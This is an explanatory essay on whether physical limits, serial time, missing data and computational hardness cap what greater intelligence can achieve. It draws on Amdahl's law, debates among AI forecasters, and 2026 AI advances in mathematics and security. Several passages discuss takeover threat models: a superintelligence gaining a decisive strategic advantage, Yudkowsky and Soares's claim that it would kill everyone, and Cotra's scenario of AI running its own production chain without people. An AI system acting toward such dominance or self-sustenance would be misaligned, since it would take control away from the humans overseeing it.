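# Domains where physical limits cap the payoff of greater intelligence

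## What it means for intelligence to meet a limit

More intelligence usually improves the result of an activity, but in some activities the improvement runs out early because something else limits the result, such as the grip of a tyre, the months a tumour takes to grow in a mouse, or a measurement nobody has taken. A much more intelligent agent would then do little better than a skilled human. Economists have long known a version of this problem, in which extra workers on a farm of fixed size add less and less to the harvest. Computer engineers have argued about another version since the 1960s. AI researchers have taken up the problem because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

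How much a superintelligence could do depends heavily on how common activities are in which physical limits cap the payoff of intelligence. If they make up most of what matters, a superintelligence would plan extremely well but still have to wait as long as everyone else for deliveries and lab results. If they are rare, a lead in intelligence might grow into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough to completely dominate all rivals.

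### How intelligent a system can get, and what that achieves

The *payoff of intelligence* is how much a real-world result improves when the thinking behind it gets better or faster and the other inputs stay the same. This is a separate question from how intelligent a machine can become. The payoff can be small even for an agent of unlimited intelligence, which would only draw against a competent child at noughts and crosses.

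*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several ceilings on intelligence itself that might stop an AI system that keeps building better successors: the best chip that silicon allows, the best algorithm that neural networks allow, gaps in the training data, and the energy of a single star. Ord also thinks that each round of AI research has some minimum duration. The same list includes limits on the payoff of intelligence, which would remain if AI development never met an obstacle. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and might face predictions that are intractable for anyone.

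So a person can expect very capable AI and still expect it to meet limits. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) hold both views in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together. To count as superintelligent by their standard, a system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They add that even this system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

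The two questions overlap in one place, AI research. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to wait for the outcomes of their experiments. A limit on what thinking achieves can therefore also slow the growth of intelligence.

### Ceiling, headroom, bottleneck

A car with a top speed of 20 metres per second takes at least 500 seconds to cover a 10 km route, whoever drives it. That time is the *ceiling*, the best result any agent, however intelligent, could achieve at the task with the means given. (When the result is a time, the ceiling is a minimum.) If the best driver so far has taken 510 seconds, the *headroom*, or gap between the best performance and the ceiling, is 10 seconds, about 2%. A superintelligent driver could improve on that time by at most 10 seconds, even by taking every bend perfectly.

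Approaching a ceiling often brings *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of intelligence improves the result less than the one before. Suppose the driver started at 540 seconds and each year of practice halves the gap to the ceiling. The first year saves 20 seconds, the second 10, and the third 5.

Much of the argument about limits depends on what "with the means given" covers. Someone with money and a year could fit a better engine, and then 20 metres per second would no longer be part of the ceiling. That speed is a *bottleneck*, a scarce input other than intelligence that limits a result and that time or money can increase. People who expect a great deal from superintelligence tend to say that it would design the better engine, or ask whether anyone needs to make the trip. People who expect less reply that somebody then has to build the engine, test it and pay for it, and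 that each of those jobs has its own ceiling and bottlenecks. The two sides often hold different things fixed, and the shorter the period, the more there is to hold fixed.

Measuring headroom also requires an independent estimate of the ceiling, from physics or from a computed optimum. A long plateau in human performance is by itself weak evidence that people have reached the ceiling, since they may all be missing the same thing.

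### Where the limits come from

Genewein and colleagues draw up a table of fundamental limits that would bind any superintelligence, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar list of factors that limit or complement intelligence. With the rows of the DeepMind table slightly rearranged, there are six kinds:

- Physical law. No signal outruns light. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, Bremermann's limit a maximum speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound a maximum amount of information in a finite space with finite energy.
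- Real time. The world runs at its own pace, and an experiment that nobody can simulate precisely enough takes as long as it takes. The DeepMind examples are the weather, organisms, economies and societies. Where steps must follow one another, their durations add up to *serial time*, which extra people and machines cannot shorten by working side by side.
- Manipulation of matter. Some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically out of reach with finite space and energy. The rest still take time, energy and materials to build.
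- Missing information. Observations are incomplete and instruments have finite precision, and no amount of reasoning recovers a fact on which the available data have no bearing.
- Unpredictability. In some systems tiny errors of measurement grow until the forecast is worthless. *Irreducible error* is the part of a prediction error that no forecaster could remove with the information available. The DeepMind table puts this in one row with missing information, but the two behave differently in practice: people can often fill a gap in the data by going out and measuring, whereas in a chaotic system a large gain in precision may add only a little foresight.
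- Computational hardness. Some problems require more steps than any computer could carry out, and some mathematical questions have no general method of solution at all. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) adds a point about time. In certain problems each step needs the result of the previous one, so more processors do not help. Its examples include the evolution of physical systems and cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours.

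All of this is well established, but it settles little about what is achievable in practice. Light covers the 10 km route in about 33 microseconds, so the speed of light alone would permit a trip about 15 million times faster than the car's. Genewein and colleagues similarly warn that it is not easy to tell from the limits in their table whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

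Genewein and colleagues illustrate hardness with chess. Provably perfect play requires searching a game tree too large for even very advanced computers, so a superintelligence will not achieve it. This hardly matters, because programs play extremely well with heuristics and approximations that need a tiny fraction of the computation. Genewein and colleagues therefore call negative results of this kind somewhat "vacuous" in practice. A useful negative result would concern a problem that is hard to solve exactly and also has no good approximate solution, but theory has much less to offer there. They suspect that for many problems of interest, the only way to learn how good an approximation can get is to find it and run it.

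Judging whether a limit matters therefore requires working out the ceiling for a particular task with particular means. The binding constraint will usually be something more ordinary than the speed of light, such as a furnace, a growing season or a missing dataset.

### Amdahl's law

Most real projects are mixtures of thinking and other things, and there is a simple formula for what happens when only one ingredient speeds up. Let the whole project take one unit of time, and let *f* be the fraction of it that consists of thinking. Now make the thinking *s* times faster. The thinking takes *f*/*s*, the rest still takes 1 − *f*, and so

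speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches a cap of 1/(1 − *f*). If 80% of a project is thinking (*f* = 0.8), even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only five times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 2x faster | 10x faster | 100x faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
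| 80% | 1.7x | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 95% | 1.9x | 6.9x | 16.8x | 20x |

In the middle row, raising the speed of thinking from 10x to 100x adds 1.2 to the overall speed-up, and all further increases together add 0.2. Once thinking is fast, the overall speed-up depends far more on how much of the work is thinking than on how fast the thinking is.

The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, though Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. In that paper he defended the single fast computer against proposals to wire many processors together. About 40% of the instructions in production runs were for data housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. A dedicated machine might halve that share but would very probably not cut it to a third. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. (Half of 40% is 20%, and 1/0.2 is five.)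 But he also remarked that engineers had so far overcome each successive obstacle in computer design.

The same arithmetic applies to laboratories. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) models a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of lab work that automation could speed up, and 3 months of biological processes that it could not. If cognitive work becomes 100 times faster and lab work 25 times faster, the project takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months. The project is then ten times faster, and the fixed biological time has risen from 8% of the total to 83%. If only the cognitive work speeds up, the project still takes just over a year.

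The factors of 100 and 25 are generous, because Hebenstreit and colleagues took them from the upper range of speed-ups in the literature, most of which concern isolated sub-tasks. Of the eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted, seven thought the factor for running experiments was too high, and seven thought the same of the factor for generating hypotheses. The sample is small, and the researchers answered before the AI systems of 2026 existed, so their doubts, especially about hypotheses, may be out of date. But one researcher objected that taking blood from 200 people takes a fixed amount of time, and that still holds.

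The slow part of a process need not be physical. In the literature that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed, average times for ethics approval ranged from 50 to 138 days. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to people who work with AI agents, treating human thought as the slow part. Agents do the routine subtasks in parallel, but the human still has to handle whatever is new, so the share of novel work limits the overall speedup.

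The oldest objection to the cap challenges its assumption that the task is fixed. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The sequential part of three engineering programs was between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work, for which Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's group measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. This did not contradict the formula, because the group had given the larger machine larger problems, and the parallel part of the work grew while the sequential part stayed about the same. People generally take on larger problems when they have more capacity. If thinking became 100 times faster, a laboratory might keep its old schedule and put 100 times as much analysis into the same experiments. The benefit would depend on how quickly the returns to extra analysis diminish.

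The formula also treats the remaining fraction, 1 − *f*, as fixed. A commenter in the forum discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* grants that the slowest step can hold up a complex process, but notes that superhuman judgement about which experiments to run could partly compensate. Fewer experiments would fail, which would shrink the non-thinking part of the project. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out of their model the related possibility that simulations replace some experiments altogether. The most important gap in arguments from Amdahl's law seems to be that the law describes *faster* thinking quite well but doesn't account for *better* thinking.

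A current dispute shows how much the size of *f* matters. In a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with the company's model Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Yet Anthropic put the gain to its research and development as a whole at "well short of" 2x. According to a note from the evaluation group METR (2026), the two figures are compatible because AI research depends on computing power as well as labour. METR guesses that overall progress doubles once researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. Anthropic estimates that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, or something like 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that 40x faster labour would yield much more than a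 doubling. In terms of Amdahl's formula, the disagreement is roughly about *f*, labour's share of the job, which is about half on Anthropic's figure and about 70% on METR's. The translation is crude because computing power is an input that staff can use well or badly, whereas Amdahl's remainder is a fixed stretch of time.

### Diminishing on which scale?

Whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the result. In chess, Ord's example, players' strengths are usually given as Elo ratings. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Chess programs have gained Elo at a roughly steady rate. Some papers conclude that chess AI improves "only" linearly, in contrast to other fields, but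 Ord observes that the same record shows exponential improvement in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Progress seems to stagnate when measured by the percentage of games won, because odds of ten to one, a hundred to one and a thousand to one correspond to winning 91%, 99% and 99.9% of games.

Whether a ceiling exists can depend on how performance is measured. Ord compares two measures of the same system. The share of answers it gets right can never exceed 100%, but the average time it runs before making a mistake has no upper limit and goes to infinity as that share approaches 100%.

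A claim of diminishing returns means little until someone specifies the scale, and the right scale depends on what people want from the result. Seconds, tonnes and joules are safer than abstract scores because everyone agrees on what they mean, but people still have to choose which scale to use. For example, a driver who cuts a route from 510 seconds to 509 saves 0.2% of the time, but against a rival who always takes 510 seconds, the same driver goes from always tying to always winning.

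## The case that limits take over soon

Some people who think AI is already more intelligent than humans, or soon will be, still expect the world to change slowly. They disagree with what Williams (2026) calls the "superintelligence perspective" in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. This is the view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that systems far more capable than any human will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. They mainly dispute the last claim.

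At its strongest, their argument has three premises:

1. In most tasks there is a best possible result, and the gains shrink as performance approaches it.
2. In most tasks that matter, skilled people with good tools already come close to that result.
3. Raising the ceiling takes inputs other than thinking, such as measurements, machines, materials and time.

If all three hold, a far more intelligent system would improve most results only slightly until the other inputs grew. The argument covers only *most* tasks, so a lot depends on which tasks are the exceptions.

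### Why there would be a best possible result

François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests for AI, argued in March 2026 that people wrongly picture intelligence as an unbounded quantity, like height. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes him calling it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, becoming more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, and once it is nearly spherical, any improvement is marginal.

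The idea has roots in Chollet's earlier paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. A given amount of experience contains only so much information, which limits what anyone can learn from it. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 100 times and knows nothing else about it. Their best estimate of how often it lands heads will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Thinking harder doesn't shrink that error, but another 300 tosses would halve it.

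Chollet grants that individual humans are not quite at the bound, and that machines have advantages besides intelligence in his sense, including speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he says people can get most of these advantages from external tools. This seems to underrate speed, since a notebook improves a person's recall but doesn't let them do a year's reasoning overnight. If faster thinking counts towards the payoff of intelligence, Chollet's bound leaves much of that payoff intact.

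Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single number but thinks the post is mostly wrong. One problem with the image of the ball is that small improvements add up over long tasks. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per step, that rises to 90%.

*The Structure of Opacity* presents a more general version of the idea, treating intelligence as the ability to exploit structure. A superintelligence would find any existing shortcuts but could not create new ones, and it would often have to search for a shortcut before knowing whether there was one. This is plausible, but it also means that humans can't easily tell where no shortcuts remain.

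### How close people already are

Most of the disagreement is about whether skilled people already perform close to the limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that they usually do. They think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which human limitations leave AI room to do much better. In many others, they say, irreducible error is high and people already perform about as well as it permits.

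In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human ability. In chess the limit is computation, so a machine that calculates more moves can beat people easily. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is a lack of knowledge. Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Forecasting tournaments can test this prediction.

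The economics writer Noah Smith made a similar point about everyday judgement. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person if the subject were where to get lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better than that at choosing lunch.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers some support from decision software, which scores options against weighted criteria. He writes that even in restricted engineering and business problems, this software rarely chooses better than an experienced expert. But people have to write the criteria by hand, and Heylighen accepts that systems that learn their criteria may well do better.

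But hardly anyone has measured these ceilings, and writing has no agreed unit of quality. People judge how much better an essay or a business plan could be by imagining a better one, and anyone who could imagine it in detail could probably write it. So people's sense that a task has little room for improvement is weak evidence, especially when they are judging their own performance.

### What thinking cannot supply

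The claim that progress needs more than thought predates current AI systems. In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing. He argued that no mind could work out how the body ages just by reading the existing literature, and that experiments on living things take time. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a related point in a 2016 talk, when he said that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, would have had trouble getting his cat into a carrier.

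The investor Clifford Sosin developed the idea in a 2026 essay, arguing that people know few, scattered facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps. *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, a summary of the essay, lists law, coding and mathematics as fields where this works well, because the facts are known and the rules are consistent. In biology, materials, economies and ecosystems, reasoning can't replace testing. A smarter reasoner would fill the gaps faster and better, but it would not produce new facts.

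Part of the argument is that nothing smaller than the universe could simulate it perfectly. As with perfect play in chess, this limit matters little where good approximations exist. For example, engineers design bridges without tracking every atom.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They say that power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age but can do vastly more because they have better technology. AI is also technology, so on this view an AI system should be compared with a group of people who also have AI.

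This argument has two problems. First, much of that technology came from thinking, so intelligence and technology are less distinct than they seem. Second, if we always assess "humans with AI" as a unit, any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in human ability, even when the humans contribute nothing. In chess, human-computer teams beat computers alone for some years, until the humans stopped adding anything useful.

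More recently, Narayanan has pointed to software companies, where many people expected output to increase dramatically once AI wrote nearly all the code. AI now does this at many companies, but according to Narayanan they ship software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task, while humans keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. But that makes the bottleneck partly a choice, and a firm under pressure from competitors could choose differently.

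Radiology is another of his examples. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are known to do anything better than AI. The example shows that a job can outlast the automation of its tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about whether diagnoses could get better.

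Economists can express the same idea with complements, inputs that are each worth more when there is more of the other. Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu do this in a model where extra intelligence adds less and less unless physical capacity grows too.

### How output could grow without much smarter machines

Smith thinks individual human minds may already be near the point of diminishing returns. He still expects that AI could raise productivity enormously, for three reasons.

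One is that people can copy machines. Birth rates limit the number of human minds, but anyone with enough capital can build more data centres, run more AI systems and make robots for the physical work. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. This is consistent with the premises, because robots are one of the scarce inputs, but it suggests that the bottlenecks would loosen as fast as factories can make machines.

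His next reason concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says that not even Zeiss knows how it does this, because the skill is made up of countless small tricks spread across its employees. Chinese refiners of rare earths have likewise accumulated tricks over four decades. AI could watch workers through cameras and sensors, combine what they do, and suggest small changes for the plant to try. Many of those trials would fail, so the method still depends on the contact with reality that Sosin calls for, and the gain would come from running the trials faster.

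Finally, Smith suggests there may be "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but that a machine could still use. His main example is language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication and made little progress, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone stating the rules. Plasmas, turbulence or economies might be similar.

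This last suggestion threatens the case for early limits. If cloud laws are common, smarter machines could reduce some of the error that looks irreducible to people, and Smith accepts that Chollet would then be wrong. Nobody knows how common such laws are. Smith's other two reasons do not depend on machines being much smarter than humans, which may help explain why Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that AI safety discussions should centre on AI rapidly improving itself.

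### Mathematics had enormous headroom

If long effort by talented people brings a field close to its limit, mathematics should have been close. Mathematicians had spent decades on its famous problems, and more than a century on some of them, with the help of computers and a large shared literature.

In 2026, AI resolved many of those problems within months. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were resolved in any single year. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

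Only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems were counterexamples, which a long search can sometimes find without much insight. The share among human results over the past decade was a quarter.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October 6 release of papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. The work was also cheap, since each result took on average about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. But the model had limits, since the release covers fewer than one in ten of the problems the model was given.

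People had missed a lot, even though at least some of the ingredients were already in the literature. One of the October papers proves that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the primes are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. (The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.) Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

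Mathematicians' comments in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) support the same conclusion. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. The trick replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Tim Santens had considered the result about the zeta function "complete science fiction".

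Sceptics could point out that many less famous problems stay open because few people try them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before AI had much effect, and that some of the solutions were already years old. But neglect can hardly explain why a third of the hundred most discussed problems in the subject have been solved.

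So expert performance in mathematics was far below the ceiling, and experts did not know it. The effect outside mathematics has been small so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results. They include a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the gain is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. The theorem about zeta zeros removes chance from some tests of whether a number is prime, but Leech and colleagues note that the versions that rely on chance were already fast. Aaronson does expect practical uses to follow if people come to understand the new ideas or let AI models apply them.

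### Which tasks resemble mathematics

Defenders of early limits can reasonably reply that mathematics is a special case. It needs no experiments, so someone at a desk has everything required to settle a problem. Its answers can also be checked from the proofs alone. For 42% of the October problems, OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. People found errors quickly too, with three withdrawals and fourteen repairs within four days. Sosin's essay, as summarised, already places mathematics among the easy fields, and Narayanan and Kapoor could class it with chess.

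Finding security flaws in software has both properties. The code is all there to read, and an attack either works or it doesn't. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public records from August, found a sharp rise in reported flaws:

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to June 24) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to August 5) |
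| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to August 4) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to August 11) |

AI is responsible for only part of this. According to the records, it accounts for much of the increase in cURL and OpenSSL, but only 11% of the 2026 reports for Firefox and about 1% for Microsoft. The effect on attacks also looks smaller. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly disclosed flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, and the number known to have been exploited rose 10%, although exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure.

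Optimisation suggests that these two properties may not be enough. In tasks such as making a chess program stronger or training a small neural network in less time, a computer can easily score each attempt. Yet the same survey found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series it tracked. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. AI set a record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but that was not an unusually large improvement by historical standards.

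The lack of acceleration on these tasks as of August 2026 is poor evidence of a permanent limit. A nearby ceiling can't fully explain Stockfish's record, because a program that keeps gaining 50 points a year evidently still has room to improve. Other possible explanations, according to the survey, are that people have spent less on using AI for optimisation, that AI is worse at it, or that companies are keeping their discoveries secret. The date also matters, because the survey found only weak evidence of acceleration on the best-known lists of mathematical problems less than eight weeks before OpenAI's release.

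Most jobs are only partly like mathematics. A lawyer can check a citation in minutes but may wait years to learn whether a contract was well drafted. A programmer can run tests at once but has to wait until people use the product to learn whether it is any good. Medicine and economic policy are even less like mathematics, because the facts that would settle a question often don't exist until somebody runs a trial or a policy takes effect.

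This probably leaves mathematics in the minority, as the sceptics say, but a minority of tasks can matter a great deal. Finding flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids closely resembles mathematics, and designing better AI algorithms partly resembles it, although the training runs take time. An argument about most tasks doesn't show that people are near the ceiling in either of these.

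## The case that limits are distant or give way

People who expect superintelligence to change the world quickly give two replies to the case for early limits, and often conflate them. The first is that limits exist but lie so far above human performance that they hardly matter. The second is that many limits bind today, but intelligent systems would loosen them over time.

If the limits are distant, a superintelligence should do far better than people almost at once, using existing tools. If the limits instead hold for a while and then give way, its first years might look disappointing, because it would have to wait for lab results, permits and machines to carry out even excellent plans.

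### How far brains are from what physics allows

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think brains are nowhere near the best thinking machines that physics permits. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with anything like current methods. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while by their account even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if a machine needed a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, they argue, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a human and do a year's thinking in under an hour.

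Yudkowsky and Soares offer this figure as a rough indication of what is physically possible and don't claim to have modelled a neuron. It leaves out the steps that determine whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if those steps needed well over a thousand serial operations.

Speed is one of six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that Genewein and colleagues list in the DeepMind report. All six grow with more computing power:

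- AI can take in and put out information faster. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- It can think faster, either by running each step more quickly or by running more steps side by side.
- It can hold far more in working memory and memorise large parts of the internet.
- It can move from one computer to another, and so outlive its hardware or upgrade it.
- People can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and start or stop copies as they need them.
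- Copies can share what they learn directly. Similar copies can even pool the raw adjustments that learning makes to their networks.

Copying AI systems could matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, is growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, people could run about 10 billion copies, more than there are humans, for every copy they can run today.

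But most of these advantages only add thinking, which makes *s* enormous in Amdahl's formula and leaves *f* unchanged. Shared experience also helps with missing information. A surgeon learns mainly from a few thousand operations of their own. An AI system that controlled ten thousand surgical robots could learn from all of their operations at once, though it would still have to wait five years to measure five-year survival.

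### Why hard problems do not protect people

Some critics expect computational hardness to hold AI back. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam argued that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, and that designing intelligence is probably one of them. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intended intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so there would be no runaway growth.

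The writer Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such an AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort. Naam's calculation also assumes fixed resources, but a capable agent could acquire more computers.

Gwern then breaks the general argument into steps, all of which the conclusion needs, and thinks each one is questionable or false. According to this argument, the tasks that matter belong to hard classes of problem, so anyone can solve only small cases of them. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, gain only slightly more from them, and change little in the long run.

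The step that relies on hard problem classes fails because the theorems usually concern exact solutions that work even in the worst case. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The number of possible routes grows very rapidly as cities are added, yet researchers have found the optimal route through 85,900 points. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

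An agent can also change the problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a human worker, but the owner can put lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its position. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. If that is right, we might be able to control some processes that nobody can forecast.

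Good approximations mean that a hard problem need not stop a machine, but they may also leave the machine very little to gain. If people with 2007 software got within 0.05% of the shortest route, no superintelligence can shorten that route by more than 0.05%. Gwern's argument is a stronger challenge to sceptics where good approximations exist but people haven't found them yet. Protein folding used to be such a case. Naam cited it as a problem too hard for computers to scale up, but DeepMind's AlphaFold later learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately, using structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

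Gwern argues that even small gains can have large consequences. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. In chess, Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The gap implies that Komodo would score about 94% against Carlsen at his best. If no games were drawn, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time. Shipping firms keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit, so a firm that cut the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning could get well ahead of its competitors.

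A small edge can bring a large payoff when the prize goes to whoever comes first. It doesn't help much with goals that involve no rival, such as using less fuel or curing a disease, where a 1% improvement brings only 1% more benefit. Small edges can also compound, but how quickly depends on how long each round takes. An investor who beats the market by 1% a year needs 70 years to end up with twice as much as one who matches it. A program that trades or hacks thousands of times a day could compound an edge much faster than a company that has to build and test a machine in each round.

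Like Genewein and colleagues, Gwern concludes that nobody can read off practical limits from complexity theory alone.

### A limit can bind long before the physical maximum

The main weakness in arguments from physics is that other limits usually stop people well before the laws of nature do. For example, the Boeing 707 cruised at around 900 km/h in the late 1950s, and so does a modern Boeing 787. Much higher speeds are physically possible. A satellite in low orbit travels about thirty times as fast as these airliners, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, supersonic planes are loud, and too few passengers would pay for the fuel. Aircraft designers have far better tools than they had in 1958, but most of the benefit has gone into fuel economy and safety rather than speed.

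Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that a superintelligence wouldn't be limited to today's technology. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they say their book shows a superintelligence pushing its technology, including artificial versions of ribosomes (the protein factories inside cells), to the limits of physical possibility. They accept that nobody can say exactly which technologies a superintelligence would use, but consider it "an easier call" that those technologies would run close to the physical limits.

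This may well turn out to be true. Bacteria show that microscopic machines can copy themselves from common materials within hours. But neither bacteria nor the argument from physics shows how many rounds of building and testing current laboratories would need to make an artificial version.

### Radical technology within a year or two

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technology radically faster than humans could. Within a year or two of starting, she writes, they will probably have "truly sci-fi technologies", such as spacecraft that approach the speed of light and molecular-scale machinery. The passage appears in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which objects that hardly anyone estimates how difficult each such technology would be to build.

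Cotra gave more of the steps in an October 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. She said that in the early 2030s, AI will probably be better than the best human expert at every task people can do remotely from a computer. Such systems could use human labour to build robots. Within a year or two, they might control enough machinery to make more of themselves, including mining the raw materials, running the chip factories and doing the repairs. She also sees a "pretty good chance" of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050, a change as big as the one from hunter-gatherers to the present.

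In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes an end point she calls supremacy in AI production, at which the whole chain that makes and runs AI, from power plants to chip factories, would produce more without people than with them. She thinks humans would by then be worse than useless in practically any contest with a measurable physical outcome, such as mining ore or sending something to space. She writes that once AI has mastered AI research, getting there would mainly require deploying AI widely and building enough robots and other machines for it to operate.

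The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is the slow part. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra debate when AI systems could keep their own population growing if every human died. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Lee's main example is Starship's small wheeled delivery robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where they delivered lunch along the pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think they needed any major hardware breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, maintenance and thin profit margins are to blame. These problems would be worse for humanoid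 robots, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying.

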